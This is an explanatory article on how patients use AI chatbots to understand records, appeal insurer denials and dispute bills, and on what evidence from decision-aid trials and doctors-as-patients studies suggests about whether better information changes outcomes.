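# AI and Patient Power: How People Can Use AI to Advocate for Their Own Health Care, and Whether It Changes Results

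## What power patients lack in health care and what AI might change

Patient self-advocacy is the work that patients and their families do to get the care, information and payment they think they should have. It includes asking a doctor for a test, getting a medical record, appealing an insurer's refusal to pay and disputing a hospital bill. People have long done this work with help from relatives, patient groups and, since the 1990s, the internet. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many have also used chatbots. A chatbot lets people talk to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from text and answers in ordinary language. Chatbots can explain a laboratory result, list questions for an appointment or draft a letter of appeal at any hour, for little or no money.

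A person can feel well informed after talking to a chatbot and still get the same treatment, the same refusal and the same bill. Lack of knowledge is only one of the reasons patients are usually the weaker party in health care, though it is the one a chatbot addresses most directly.

### Why patients are usually the weaker party

The standard account of the knowledge gap comes from the American economist Kenneth Arrow. In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), he traced virtually all of the differences between medicine and an ordinary market to uncertainty. Part of that uncertainty is unequal, because the physician knows far more than the patient about what a treatment may do, and both are aware of this. Economists call this an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows much more than the other about what the patient needs, what treatment costs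 or how good it is.

Arrow argued that customers are seldom hurt by knowing less than manufacturers about how to make a product, because they can judge well enough what it will do for them. Patients cannot judge an operation that way, because they cannot try surgery beforehand and severe illness is too rare for most people to learn from experience. Buying the missing knowledge is also hard, since a buyer who knew enough to value a piece of medical information would already have it.

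In Arrow's account, patients rely on trust because they can't check the physician's work. They hand over much of their freedom to choose, and society makes this tolerable by licensing physicians and expecting them to advise without regard to their own income. Two of Arrow's footnotes are relevant to chatbots. In one, he remarks that the economic effect depends on how large both parties believe the gap in their knowledge to be, whatever its real size. In the other, he concedes that patients can buy some protection by paying for additional opinions. A chatbot can provide another opinion for almost no money, though the quality may vary. It can also change how large patients believe the gap is, even if they learn nothing.

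Patients also lack time. They may wait months for an appointment that lasts minutes, and they are often ill, frightened or in pain during it. They also lack experience with the rules of appeals and billing, which a claims clerk applies every day and most patients encounter once or twice in a lifetime. The Miami Herald's *Patients are using chatbots to fight medical bills, with mixed results* describes Michelle Maziar, a consultant in Atlanta who was trying to recover $3,140 from an insurer. ChatGPT suggested contacting the state insurance commissioner. A professional patient advocate who reviewed the advice noticed that the commissioner couldn't help because Maziar's former employer, the city of Atlanta, insured its own staff, a detail few people would think to check.

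Last, patients often have no alternative to their doctor or insurer. Arrow pointed out that licensing laws exclude cheaper substitutes for physicians, and that some prepaid plans tie patients to a particular group of doctors. American insurers' networks similarly limit the choice of doctors today, and many employees have whichever insurer their employer picked. Insurance also removes the patient's reason to compare prices. Arrow saw that institutions tend to replace that market pressure with direct control, so the patient has to deal with them as well as the doctor.

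### What a patient can do when the answer is no

A patient's bargaining position depends on what they can do after a refusal: argue from evidence, use a formal right, complain, or go elsewhere. Information helps a great deal with arguing, and it helps with formal rights the patient did not know about. It helps much less when the patient cannot easily go elsewhere, for example when the only neurologist within two hours' drive has declined to order a scan.

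The patient's position also depends on who is refusing. A clinician has a professional duty to the patient, sits in the same room and can change course mid-conversation, so a good argument may be enough. But the patient usually cannot compel a clinician to prescribe anything. Arrow thought arm's-length bargaining was logically compatible with trust between doctor and patient but psychologically at odds with it. A patient who presses too hard, treating the consultation as a negotiation, may damage a relationship they still need.

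An insurer's reviewer has probably never met the patient and works from a contract and a set of criteria. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, from the American health policy research organization KFF, explains that insurers make some decisions before treatment, through prior authorization, and others afterwards, through claims review. Arrow could still write that third parties accept a physician's certification of illness as especially reliable, but prior authorization assumes that the doctor's word is not enough. The patient's power here comes mainly from formal rights to an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider, and an external review, which sends the dispute to an independent reviewer. Meeting the plan's criteria and deadlines matters more than arguing eloquently.

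When a patient disputes a hospital bill, the care has already happened and the disagreement is about money. The patient may not have paid the whole bill yet, which gives them real leverage, but the billing office can respond by sending the debt to a collection agency.

### The argument that AI shifts power

Those who expect AI to strengthen patients mostly come out of the e-patient movement, which formed around people who used the early internet to manage their own illnesses. Its pioneer, the family physician Tom Ferguson, predicted in 2002 that patients' online networks would grow into guidance systems that patients would use to direct more and more of their own care. *From E-Patients to AI Patients* (Woods, Greene and colleagues, 2025) traces the movement from Ferguson through "Dr. Google", the nickname for patients' online searching, to today's chatbots. The movement has some solid achievements.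 In 2014, people with type 1 diabetes who were tired of waiting for manufacturers built a device that adjusted an insulin pump automatically, years before commercial versions were available (Mesko, 2025, *The Evolution of Patient Empowerment and Its Impact on Health Care's Future*).

In March 2024, the patient advocate Dave deBronkart quoted a fellow advocate, Grace Cordovano, on the blog e-Patient Dave as saying, "Patients are end users of AI." (Ferguson's 2002 article used the same term in its title, *From patients to end users*.) The two started a campaign under the hashtag #PatientsUseAI. They complained that the people writing rules for AI in medicine were ignoring the patients who already used it for their own purposes. They wanted patients consulted before the rules were settled, because in their experience institutions that consult patients afterwards tend to say it is too late to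 change anything.

Patients and families choose and instruct patient-directed AI for their own purposes, while hospitals, clinics and insurers choose and run institutional AI for theirs. Both kinds may use the same underlying model. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of institutional AI, in which a patient exchanged friendly messages with "Jennifer" at a clinic about refills and scheduling, asked to say hello to her at the next visit, and learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. A patient who asks ChatGPT whether the clinic's advice makes sense is using patient-directed AI, although the company that makes ChatGPT has commercial interests that may not match the patient's.

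Hugo Campos, a patient advocate with a genetic heart condition, and his co-authors make the fullest case that AI of this second sort changes the relationship between patients and doctors. LLMs summarize technical literature and scattered test results at the reading level and in the language a family needs. Patients can then inform their doctors as well as learn from them. Patients may also be freer to use AI than their doctors, who need an employer's permission and worry about liability. Campos and colleagues conclude that LLMs are "a powerful corrective to power and knowledge imbalances".

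Their main example is Campos's elderly father, who developed a severe itchy rash when the earliest dermatology appointment was months away. Campos downloaded his father's notes and blood tests, photographed the rash and gave all of this to several chatbots, which suggested a possible link to his father's chronic kidney disease. Campos compared their answers, checked them online and by email with medical professionals, and put together a plan of diet changes, cooler and fewer showers, moisturizer and steroid cream. The rash improved markedly within ten days and had mostly cleared by the time of the appointment.

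This is one case, told by an unusually skilled user, and rashes sometimes clear up anyway. It is also an odd illustration of power, because the father got better without the clinic moving the appointment forward. Campos found a way to manage without the dermatologist. Selanikio (2025), in *The Empowerment of Consumers for Health*, regards this as the main development, arguing that patients have been bypassing doctors for decades, with over-the-counter drugs and then with search engines, and that AI speeds up the process. Primary care visits per person among insured Americans fell by 24.2 percent between 2008 and 2016, and the researchers who measured the drop suggested that growing comfort with online self-care might partly explain it. Bypassing doctors gives patients power, but only over problems they can treat at home. Someone who needs an operation, a scan or an expensive drug still needs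 another party to agree.

### How many people use it, and for what

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published the largest usage figures. In January, its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health care, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users did so each week. The same month, Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) cited a company figure of more than 230 million people a week asking about health and wellness. By July, the weekly number had passed 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

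Far fewer of these conversations are about health insurance. OpenAI counted between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week on the subject, including from people comparing plans, asking what a deductible is, or contesting a decision. That is roughly one in a thousand of the billions of health messages sent each week. The comparison is imprecise because the billions are worldwide, while the insurance figure comes from an account of the American system.

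OpenAI has an interest in these figures because it sells the product, and in the January document it also asks the US Food and Drug Administration for a clearer route to market for consumer AI medical devices. Its own survey found that three in five American adults had used AI for their health in the previous three months, which looks high. KFF (2026) polled a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32 percent had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year, a much longer period. Some of the difference may come from whether people count reading the AI summaries above search results as using AI. KFF's figure is safer because KFF doesn't sell a chatbot and describes its sampling in detail. Use is growing, though, and a second KFF (2026) poll in May found that 29 percent of adults consulted AI about health at least monthly, up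 from 17 percent in June 2024.

People in the earlier poll said they used AI mostly to understand medical information. Twenty-seven percent of all adults had used it to look up symptoms or conditions, 19 percent to explain a test result or diagnosis, and 16 percent to help decide whether to seek care. Among users, 19 percent said a major reason for turning to AI was that they could not afford a provider, and 18 percent said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. About six in ten of those who asked about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, while the rest had no clinician to persuade, at least on that occasion.

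### From information to result

The main doubt about the advocates' argument is that patients may lack power more than information. *Power imbalance prevents shared decision making* (Joseph-Williams, 2014) drew on a review of 44 studies of what stops patients from taking part in decisions about their care. The studies suggested that many patients who did not take part felt unable to, although many clinicians assumed they preferred to leave decisions to the doctor. The studies also suggested that knowledge alone was not enough, because patients needed power as well and found it harder to get. Patients who fear that a doctor will think them difficult may keep quiet however much they have read.

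Advocates accept a good deal of this. In their paper, Mesko and deBronkart borrow a World Bank scheme in which empowerment takes resources, the agency to use them, and a setting that lets people speak and be heard. They count information as a resource and say explicitly that it is not enough. But advocates reply that a chatbot supplies labor as well as information. Patients could already use a search engine to learn that they had a right to appeal, and now they can have a chatbot write the letter, which helps someone who is ill and short of time. They still need stamina. Walter Kerr, who has helped other people dispute bills with chatbots, told the reporters of the Miami Herald story that AI could not solve the need for persistence, and some of the people he helped gave up.

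Institutions also have AI. On a Stanford Medicine podcast, the Stanford professor Michelle Mello described an "arms race" that did not include patients, in which insurers use AI to evaluate requests for treatment and health systems use it to fight the denials.

One way to test the competing claims is to follow what has to happen between a chatbot's answer and a better outcome:

1. The patient gets correct information.
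2. The patient understands it.
3. The patient acts on it.
4. The other party changes its decision.
5. Health or cost improves.

Three terms from health research describe parts of this sequence. Health literacy, the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information, covers the first two steps and part of the third. Patient activation, a score of a person's knowledge, skill and confidence in managing their own health, mostly concerns whether the person acts. Shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together based on the evidence and the patient's priorities, is one form the fourth step can take in the consulting room, but insurers and billing offices offer nothing comparable.

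Each step depends on the one before, so the chance of completing all five is lower than the chance of completing any one. If, hypothetically, each step succeeded four times in five, about a third of patients would reach the end (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If AI made the first two steps certain, the share would rise to about half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). But if the other party gave way only one time in ten, nine in ten patients would still not reach the end, even if every other step always succeeded. Some problems, such as the rash, don't involve the fourth step, so better information can lead directly to better health. Trials of better-informed patients, discussed in the next section, give some idea of how often the other steps succeed.

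Ziegler (2026) recounts a dispute with no such shortcut. On December 28, 2023, ten days after Carol Clemens entered a skilled nursing facility following a life-threatening collapse, her insurer told her it would not pay for her to stay. She could not eat solid food, walk without help or speak more than a few words at a time, and her doctor had prescribed care until at least January 18. Clemens understood the notice and appealed immediately, so the first three steps appear to have held. A chatbot might have written her a stronger appeal, and evidence can show whether stronger appeals win. The insurer rejected hers a day after she submitted it, saying a longer stay was "not medically necessary". With nobody to pay for the bed, she went home on January 3.

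## What it is worth to be a better informed patient

For decades before chatbots, researchers tested ways of informing patients, using booklets, videos, lists of questions and access to medical records. Their trials are a baseline for AI, because a chatbot that only explains the same facts will probably get similar results. Most of the trials report process measures, which record what happened in care, such as how much the patient knew or how long the visit took, and few report health outcomes, meaning illness, function or survival.

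### Decision aids

The largest body of evidence concerns patient decision aids. At a minimum, a decision aid spells out the decision, gives evidence on each option's benefits and harms, and helps patients work out which of those matter most to them. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, first pooled trials of these aids in 2003. Its updated review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants. The trials involved 71 different decisions, most often about heart treatments, cancer screening and cancer treatment.

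People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who received usual care, and they were nearly twice as likely to judge their risks accurately. The share who left the decision to the clinician fell by 28 percent, so if 20 patients in 100 would normally do so, about 14 would with an aid. The reviewers had high confidence in these findings. They were somewhat less sure of the finding, from 21 trials, that aids made people 1.75 times as likely to reach an informed choice that matched their own values.

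Doctors sometimes worry that informed patients take longer to see. Visits lasted a minute and a half longer when patients used a decision aid during them. When patients used the aid beforehand, the review found no difference, but only five trials with 420 people measured this, and the result is compatible with visits anywhere from eight minutes shorter to two minutes longer. Patients with aids regretted their decisions about as often as patients without them.

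Cochrane's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*, a short summary of the review, reports that no trial measured whether patients ended up with the health results they had said they cared about. It also calls the evidence inadequate on whether people stuck with the option they chose and on how decision aids affect the wider health system. There is strong evidence for the first two of the five steps from information to result, some for the third, and almost none for the fifth.

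Knowing more does not always change the decision. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* pooled 19 trials of decision aids for prostate cancer screening, which has finely balanced benefits and harms. Men who used an aid knew more and felt slightly less torn about the choice, but the aids made no statistically significant difference to whether they discussed screening with a physician or were screened. The evidence was of low quality, and most of the aids omitted the accuracy of the screening tests. By contrast, an earlier edition of the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2014) found that fewer people chose major elective surgery when they had used an aid.

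Patients can turn down an operation without anyone's permission, which may be why information had a visible effect on that choice. A decision aid compares options that a clinician is usually willing to provide. It is not designed for a patient whose doctor has refused a scan or whose insurer will not pay for one, so these trials provide little evidence about the fourth step, in which the other party changes its decision.

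### Question lists, open notes and self-management courses

A question prompt list gives patients a prepared set of questions to take to an appointment. In 2007, Paul Kinnersley and colleagues reviewed 33 trials of such lists and similar help before consultations, with 8,244 patients, for Cochrane. Patients asked slightly more questions and were slightly more satisfied, but the review found no clear gain in their knowledge. These are small effects, and asking a question is still some way from getting a different treatment. (Lists that AI writes for a particular patient come later, with the evidence on preparing for appointments.)

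The OpenNotes project let patients read what their doctors had written about them. Tom Delbanco and colleagues reported its first large test in 2012, with 105 primary care doctors and more than 13,000 patients at three American sites. Depending on the site, 77 to 87 percent of the patients who read a note and answered the survey said it helped them feel more in control of their care, and 60 to 78 percent of those on medication said they took it more reliably. These figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of an effect because they depend on patients' own reports and on who chose to answer.

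The closest evidence to a trial of raising patients' activation scores comes from trials of courses in managing a long-term illness, some of which have reported better health. Kate Lorig and colleagues at Stanford randomized 952 people with chronic diseases in a trial published in 1999. After six months, those who had taken the course exercised more, rated their health higher and had spent less time in hospital than those on the waiting list. Anne Kennedy and colleagues tested England's national version of the course in a trial of 629 people, published in 2007. Participants gained confidence and a little energy, but they did not use health services significantly less. The courses also included weekly practice, goals and the company of other patients, so even the Stanford result does not show how much information alone helped.

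### Why literate patients are healthier

People with low health literacy tend to need more hospital care and, in old age, to die sooner, but low literacy may not be the cause. People who understand medical information well also tend to have more schooling, more money and safer jobs, any of which could account for their better health. Poor health can also lower literacy, since a stroke or early dementia makes a leaflet harder to read. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Teaching people to understand medical information could therefore raise their literacy scores but leave most of the causes of poor health unchanged.

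A Dutch study of a related correlation gives a sense of how much can disappear. Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw (2019), in *Do Doctors Improve the Health Care of Their Parents?*, asked what it does for parents to have a child who is a doctor. At first sight it does a great deal. Fathers of doctors were 6.6 percentage points less likely to have died by the end of 2018 than other fathers of the same age, and their health care cost about 500 euros a year less. The gap shrank as the comparison became fairer:

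| Parents of doctors compared with | Difference in deaths, fathers (percentage points) | Difference in deaths, mothers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Parents in the general population | −6.6 | −4.3 |
| Parents of other college graduates | −2.7 | −1.4 |
| Parents of other medical school applicants | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Effect estimated from the admission lottery | 0.0 | +0.7 |

The study in the last row is close to an experiment. Until 1999, the Netherlands admitted medical students by a national lottery. Better school grades improved an applicant's odds, but among people with similar grades in the same year, chance decided who got in. Applicants who lost could try again, and 42 percent of them eventually became doctors, compared with 81 percent of winners. The researchers therefore compared the parents of first-time winners with the parents of first-time losers. Because winning raised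 the chance of becoming a doctor by only 36 percentage points, they then scaled up the difference. A one-point gap in mortality between the two groups would imply that having a doctor in the family changed mortality by about 2.8 points.

They found no such gap, and no reliable difference in total costs, general practitioner visits, hospital stays or medicine use. Living within 40 kilometers of the child made no difference either. The journal version by Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw (2022) also concludes that informal access to medical expertise is not an important cause of differences in health care use and mortality.

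That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. Based on the published standard errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for fathers runs from about 2.9 percentage points fewer deaths to 2.9 points more. The study therefore can't rule out a two-point benefit, which would be large given that about 17 percent of the fathers had died. The other parents also had help. They lived in a country with universal insurance, and their children had been good enough students to apply to medical school. Many of the children who lost the lottery and chose another subject went into biomedical science, pharmacy or psychology.

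### Families with a doctor in them

In Sweden, the economists Yiqun Chen, Petra Persson and Maria Polyakova found that having a doctor in the family does improve relatives' health. They also used lotteries, which some Swedish medical schools held between 2002 and 2010 because more applicants had perfect school grades than there were places. According to Artmann and colleagues, who discuss the 2019 version of the study, it followed the relatives of 188 winners and 555 losers for up to eight years. Older relatives of the winners had fewer heart attacks and less heart failure, and were more likely to keep taking preventive drugs such as blood thinners. Younger relatives spent fewer days in hospital and were more likely to get the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer.

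With so few winners, many of the estimates were not statistically significant, and eight years is too short to learn much about deaths. So Chen and her co-authors also compared doctors' relatives with lawyers' relatives. The two professions have similar income, length of study and prestige, and the relatives' health mostly followed similar trends before the doctors and lawyers began their studies. Twenty-five years after the start of medical school, mortality was two percentage points lower among the doctors' relatives than among the lawyers' relatives.

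Artmann and colleagues tried the same comparison on their Dutch data. It showed lower mortality among doctors' parents than among lawyers' parents, even though the Dutch lottery had shown no effect. They concluded that doctors' and lawyers' families must differ in ways unrelated to medical advice. This casts serious doubt on the Swedish mortality figure, but less on the Swedish lottery, where random selection avoids that bias but the sample is small. The two countries' results also conflict less than they seem to, at least for fathers, because the Dutch confidence interval includes a fall of two points.

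In the Swedish lottery study, relatives began to benefit while the future doctors were still students. A second-year student has few contacts in hospitals and limited expertise, but knowing that patients should take their blood thinners doesn't require a medical degree. The most likely explanation is that someone in the family had started to care about such things and kept bringing them up. The study did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the kinds of care that improved.

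### Doctors as patients

Another way to isolate the effect of knowledge is to study patients who already have it. Johnson and Rehavi (2016) studied how doctors give birth in *Physicians Treating Physicians*. Childbirth suits the question because guidelines often don't specify when to stop labor and operate, American obstetricians usually earn more from a caesarean than from a vaginal delivery, and the patient is awake to object but has no time to get a second opinion.

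They begin with a simple model. An informed patient refuses an operation she does not need and is dissatisfied with the obstetrician who suggested it, while an uninformed patient accepts the advice. The obstetrician cannot be sure which kind of patient this is. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends surgery when

z ≥ z̄ − (1 − p)π / 2p

where z is the patient's medical need for a caesarean, z̄ is the level of need at which surgery becomes the better choice for health, π is the extra profit from operating, and p is the obstetrician's estimate of the chance that the patient is informed. If p is 1, the last term vanishes and the advice is purely medical. If p is 0.5, the threshold drops by half of π. If p is 0.1, it drops by four and a half times π, and many more women have surgery they do not need. Where surgery loses money, π is negative and the error runs the other way, towards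 too few operations.

The main data cover first births in California from 1996 to 2005 in families where at least one parent had a college degree. Of the 582,528 mothers, 3,286 were doctors. Outside hospitals owned by health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which are insurers that provide care themselves, the doctors' caesarean rate was 2.1 percentage points, or about 7 percent, lower than that of comparable mothers. The whole difference came from caesareans performed after the mother had tried to give birth vaginally, not from planned ones. Most of it remained when the researchers compared mothers in the same hospital. In Texas, where the researchers could identify the attending obstetrician for some years, mothers who were doctors were 6.5 percent less likely to have a caesarean than other patients of the same obstetrician, although this estimate is only marginally significant.

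Johnson and Rehavi then used the HMO hospitals to test whether financial incentives affected treatment. Those hospitals pay most of their doctors a salary and bear the cost of surgery, so they have a financial reason to avoid caesareans. Mothers who were not doctors had a caesarean rate almost five percentage points lower there than elsewhere. Mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both settings, after adjustment for risk. The hospital's finances affected the treatment of ordinary patients but apparently not of patients who were doctors. Only 520 doctors gave birth in the HMO hospitals, so this evidence is less precise than the rest.

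This is also one of the few studies here with a health outcome. Outside the HMO hospitals, doctors had fewer serious tears (1.2 percentage points below the average of 8.9 percent) and fewer infections (1.2 points below the average of 4.5 percent). Their babies needed a breathing tube slightly less often. Doctors may be better at keeping a wound clean, which could explain some of the difference in infections but not the difference in tears.

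In Texas, mothers who were doctors in specialties relevant to childbirth or surgery had caesarean rates about four percentage points below those of other mothers, while doctors in less relevant fields were only about one point below. Relevant knowledge explains this pattern better than obstetricians taking more care with colleagues, which should benefit all doctors about equally. Artmann and colleagues cite less consistent results from other countries. In a study from Taiwan, doctors and their relatives had fewer caesareans than other women, but in one from Norway they had more. They think differences in hospitals' financial incentives explain part of this.

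In ordinary medical care, expertise appears to make much less difference. Michael Frakes, Jonathan Gruber and Anupam Jena compared the care that doctors in the US military receive as patients with the care that other military personnel receive. Both groups share an employer and a health system, so they differ little in insurance and access. The doctors were only slightly more likely to avoid several kinds of care that experts consider wasteful and to get several kinds that experts consider valuable. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) reports that Frakes, Gruber and Jena concluded from this that giving patients more medical knowledge would do little to make them follow recommendations.

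Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close family in Sweden followed guidelines on prescription drugs less often than other patients did. They used national records from 2005 to 2016 to check 63 guidelines, for example that patients should take statins after a heart attack and that the elderly should avoid certain sleeping pills. Patients without medical expertise in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent for doctors and their partners, parents and children, after adjustment for income, education and other differences.

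The gap was about as large for guidelines against taking a drug as for those recommending one, so a liking for medicine among doctors' families does not seem to explain it. It was larger where the evidence for a guideline was weaker, and largest for antibiotics, where guidelines exist mainly to prevent bacterial resistance and protect the public more than the patient. Finkelstein and colleagues infer that expertise gives some people the information or the confidence to ignore guidelines they think are not in their interest. The data do not show whether those people were right, since they may have known something relevant about their own case or been overconfident. Other research has found that patients tend to do worse when practitioners depart from prescribing guidelines.

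This seems to conflict with the Swedish lottery study, in which doctors' relatives were better at taking preventive drugs. But that study measured whether people who already had a prescription kept taking the drug, while the guideline study's results also depend on what the doctor prescribed. Families with a doctor might be quicker to question a prescription and also more careful to finish the ones they accept.

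### Why the results differ

Knowledge seems to matter most when the clinician has a reason to favor one option, the guidelines allow it, and the patient can refuse. American childbirth meets all of these conditions. Dutch parents in their seventies mostly faced different circumstances. They had universal insurance, a general practitioner who decided on referrals, and illnesses for which the treatment may be much the same whoever the patient is. The effect of good advice would also be harder to detect in deaths at 75, which reflect decades of work, habits and luck, than in caesareans, which happen on a single day.

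The studies also compare experts with different groups. Military personnel and the parents of medical school applicants are not the patients with the most to gain from better information. These natural experiments provide little evidence about patients who left school early, speak the local language poorly and have nobody to ask. The effect for them could be larger, because they have more to learn, or smaller, because they have fewer of the other things a patient needs to use that knowledge.

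### What a doctor in the family provides, and what AI might copy

A relative who is a doctor provides a lot besides facts. Artmann and colleagues suggest that the relative might recommend screening and flu shots, persuade a parent to finish a course of treatment, spot a symptom early, give the general practitioner extra information, or use a professional network to reach a specialist directly. None of these studies tested a chatbot, so what follows about AI is inferred from them.

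AI could most plausibly copy the explanations in decision aids. A chatbot can describe the options and their risks much as a decision aid does, tailor the description to the patient's situation, and answer follow-up questions. Judging from the record of decision aids, it would be realistic to expect patients to know more and take a more active role, but claims of larger benefits need separate evidence.

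If this reading of the Swedish lottery is right, reminders may help patients more than explanations do. A chatbot that only answers questions can't provide them, because a patient who has forgotten about a vaccination won't ask. AI agents, which carry out tasks over time with little supervision, can send a reminder, detect that a prescription has run out and draft a message to the clinic. But people may not respond to software as they would to a daughter who calls to ask why they skipped an appointment, and they are already used to dismissing reminders on their phones.

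AI can likewise provide only some of the persistence that a relative can. An agent can keep writing follow-up letters, but it can't sit in the consulting room and refuse to leave until somebody answers the question. A woman in labor is also unlikely to be typing questions to an AI when a decision has to be made in minutes.

In Johnson and Rehavi's model, a patient who is visibly an expert gets better advice before arguing about anything, because the obstetrician believes the patient would notice bad advice. Obstetricians usually know when a patient is a doctor, but they cannot see that a patient has consulted a chatbot, and they may not consider a patient who mentions it informed (the section on asking and disagreeing covers how clinicians respond to such patients). If clinicians came to assume that most patients check their advice with a competent AI, p would rise for everybody, including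 patients who had checked nothing. That would shift power to patients, but it depends on the AI being right often enough for clinicians to expect a bad recommendation to be caught.

A doctor's contacts are the hardest advantage for an AI to copy. A doctor can call a former classmate and get a parent seen this week. An AI can find the right specialist, write the referral request and watch for cancellations, but the patient still waits in the ordinary queue.

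## Getting the medical record and understanding it with AI

A patient who tells a chatbot only that a blood test was "a bit off" will get general facts in return. A more specific explanation requires the actual results. The medical record contains laboratory values, imaging reports, the medication list and notes in which clinicians give their reasons. Patients also need the record to get a second opinion or to show an insurer that they meet its criteria.

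### Requesting the record

American patients have had a federal right to copies of their records since the early 2000s, under rules based on the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law. A hospital, clinic or insurer has 30 days to respond to a request, can take another 30 if it explains the delay, and may charge only a reasonable fee based on its costs.

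The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 made access to medical records much faster. It bans "information blocking", or unreasonably interfering with access to electronic health information. Since October 2022, the ban has applied to nearly the whole electronic record. Federal rules under the Act also require certified record software to let patients retrieve their data for free through an app they choose. Products that connect a chatbot to hospital records rely on this requirement.

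As a result, many patients can read a result in the hospital's online portal as soon as the laboratory releases it, sometimes before their doctor has seen it. Clinicians can withhold information to prevent physical harm, but generally not just because it may upset the patient. A few states delay some sensitive results, such as a new cancer diagnosis, and the right of access doesn't cover psychotherapy notes that therapists keep separately. Bryan Steitz and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 patients who had looked up results in a portal, and reported in 2023 that about 96 percent wanted to keep getting them immediately. Patients with abnormal results were more likely to say that reading them early made them more worried. Those patients have the most reason to ask a chatbot for an explanation while they wait. In a survey reported by TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site, 59 percent of people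 who used AI for health questions had asked it to interpret test results before talking to a provider.

The portal is the best place to start, but it may leave out older records, scanned letters and the images themselves. A patient can ask the medical records department for these in writing, giving the dates and the format they want. A chatbot can draft the request and list any missing documents mentioned in the records the patient already has, such as a biopsy report or a specialist's letter. If the hospital doesn't respond, the patient can complain to the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services.

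In England, most patients can read their general practitioner's (GP's) records in the NHS App. Since October 2023, the GP contract has required practices to offer online access to new entries, but patients may have to ask for older ones. Access to hospital records varies more. Data protection law also lets patients request a copy of any of their records, normally free and within a month.

The European Union's data protection law sets the same one-month limit, and in 2023 the EU's highest court confirmed that the first copy of a medical record must be free. A newer EU law, the European Health Data Space, will give patients immediate electronic access to patient summaries and prescriptions from March 2029, and to laboratory results, images and discharge reports from March 2031. Until then, online access depends heavily on the country.

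### Choosing a tool

The simplest way to use AI on a record is to paste a report into a general chatbot or upload a photograph of it. This works with any hospital in any country, and patients can see exactly what they are sharing, but the chatbot gets nothing else. Jordan Dale, a hospital doctor and the chief health AI officer at Houston Methodist Hospital, told Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, about patients who had received a different diagnosis from an AI tool. When he read their questions, he noticed that they had left out part of their medication list or had not mentioned whether a particular movement relieved the pain.

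Connected products reduce this problem by retrieving the record themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity all launched one between January and March 2026, according to *The health AI agent rush*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Microsoft's version, Copilot Health, can retrieve records from more than 50,000 American health care providers, according to *Healthcare AI market heats up* in Becker's Hospital Review.

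In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described a separate space within ChatGPT with its own privacy protections. But more than 70 percent of early users' health conversations took place outside that space, so in July OpenAI released a version that can use connected records in any conversation. Adults in the US on free or paid plans can now connect Apple Health and records from supported hospital systems. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before using this information, but users can turn the prompts off. The new design is more convenient, but if users turn off the prompts, ChatGPT may draw on their medical history in conversations that aren't about health, such as one about where to eat.

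A connected record can also be wrong or out of date. For example, a drug may stay on the medication list after the patient stops taking it, so OpenAI asks users to review their conditions and medicines after connecting. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, the connected service is meant for a user's own records. Someone managing a parent's care, as Hugo Campos did, should use a separate account or project and upload the documents there.

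Some hospitals and clinics also offer their own AI tools. Epic, whose software holds the records of many American hospitals, has announced an assistant called Emmie for its patient portal. Amazon, which owns the clinic chain One Medical, offers an AI tool to the chain's patients. These tools can work from the provider's records, and HIPAA usually applies to them. But they are institutional AI, so the provider decides which questions they may answer. Patients may also want to find out whether staff can read what they ask. Amazon's tool does not add conversations to the medical record, according to Becker's Hospital Review, but other providers' tools might.

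For a single laboratory report, pasting the text into an AI is usually enough and shares the least information. An AI product connected to medical records is more useful to someone with a long illness and years of results in several places. A hospital's AI tool works well for questions about instructions and appointments, but a patient who wants to check the hospital's judgment should also ask an AI that the hospital did not choose.

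### Deciding what to share

In an early 2026 KFF poll, 41 percent of people who used AI for health information had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes, which amounts to 13 percent of all American adults. Of those who had done so, 65 percent were concerned about the privacy of that information, compared with 77 percent of the public.

HIPAA applies only to health insurers, most health care providers, clearinghouses that process claims, and the contractors that handle data for them, which the law calls business associates. Companies that offer health chatbots directly to consumers generally belong to none of these groups, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Microsoft Copilot Health* explains, so protection comes mainly from state laws, which vary. The same model may fall under HIPAA when a hospital uses it, depending on the service, how the hospital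 sets it up, and whether the AI company has signed a business associate agreement, according to the software consultancy IntuitionLabs' *HIPAA-Compliant AI Tools for Healthcare Compared (2026)* (2026).

Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* quotes Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, warning that sharing medical records with ChatGPT Health "would remove the HIPAA protection from those records". This applies only to the copy the patient shares, because HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy. The Federal Trade Commission requires many health apps to tell users about data breaches and can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, but the company sets those promises and can change them.

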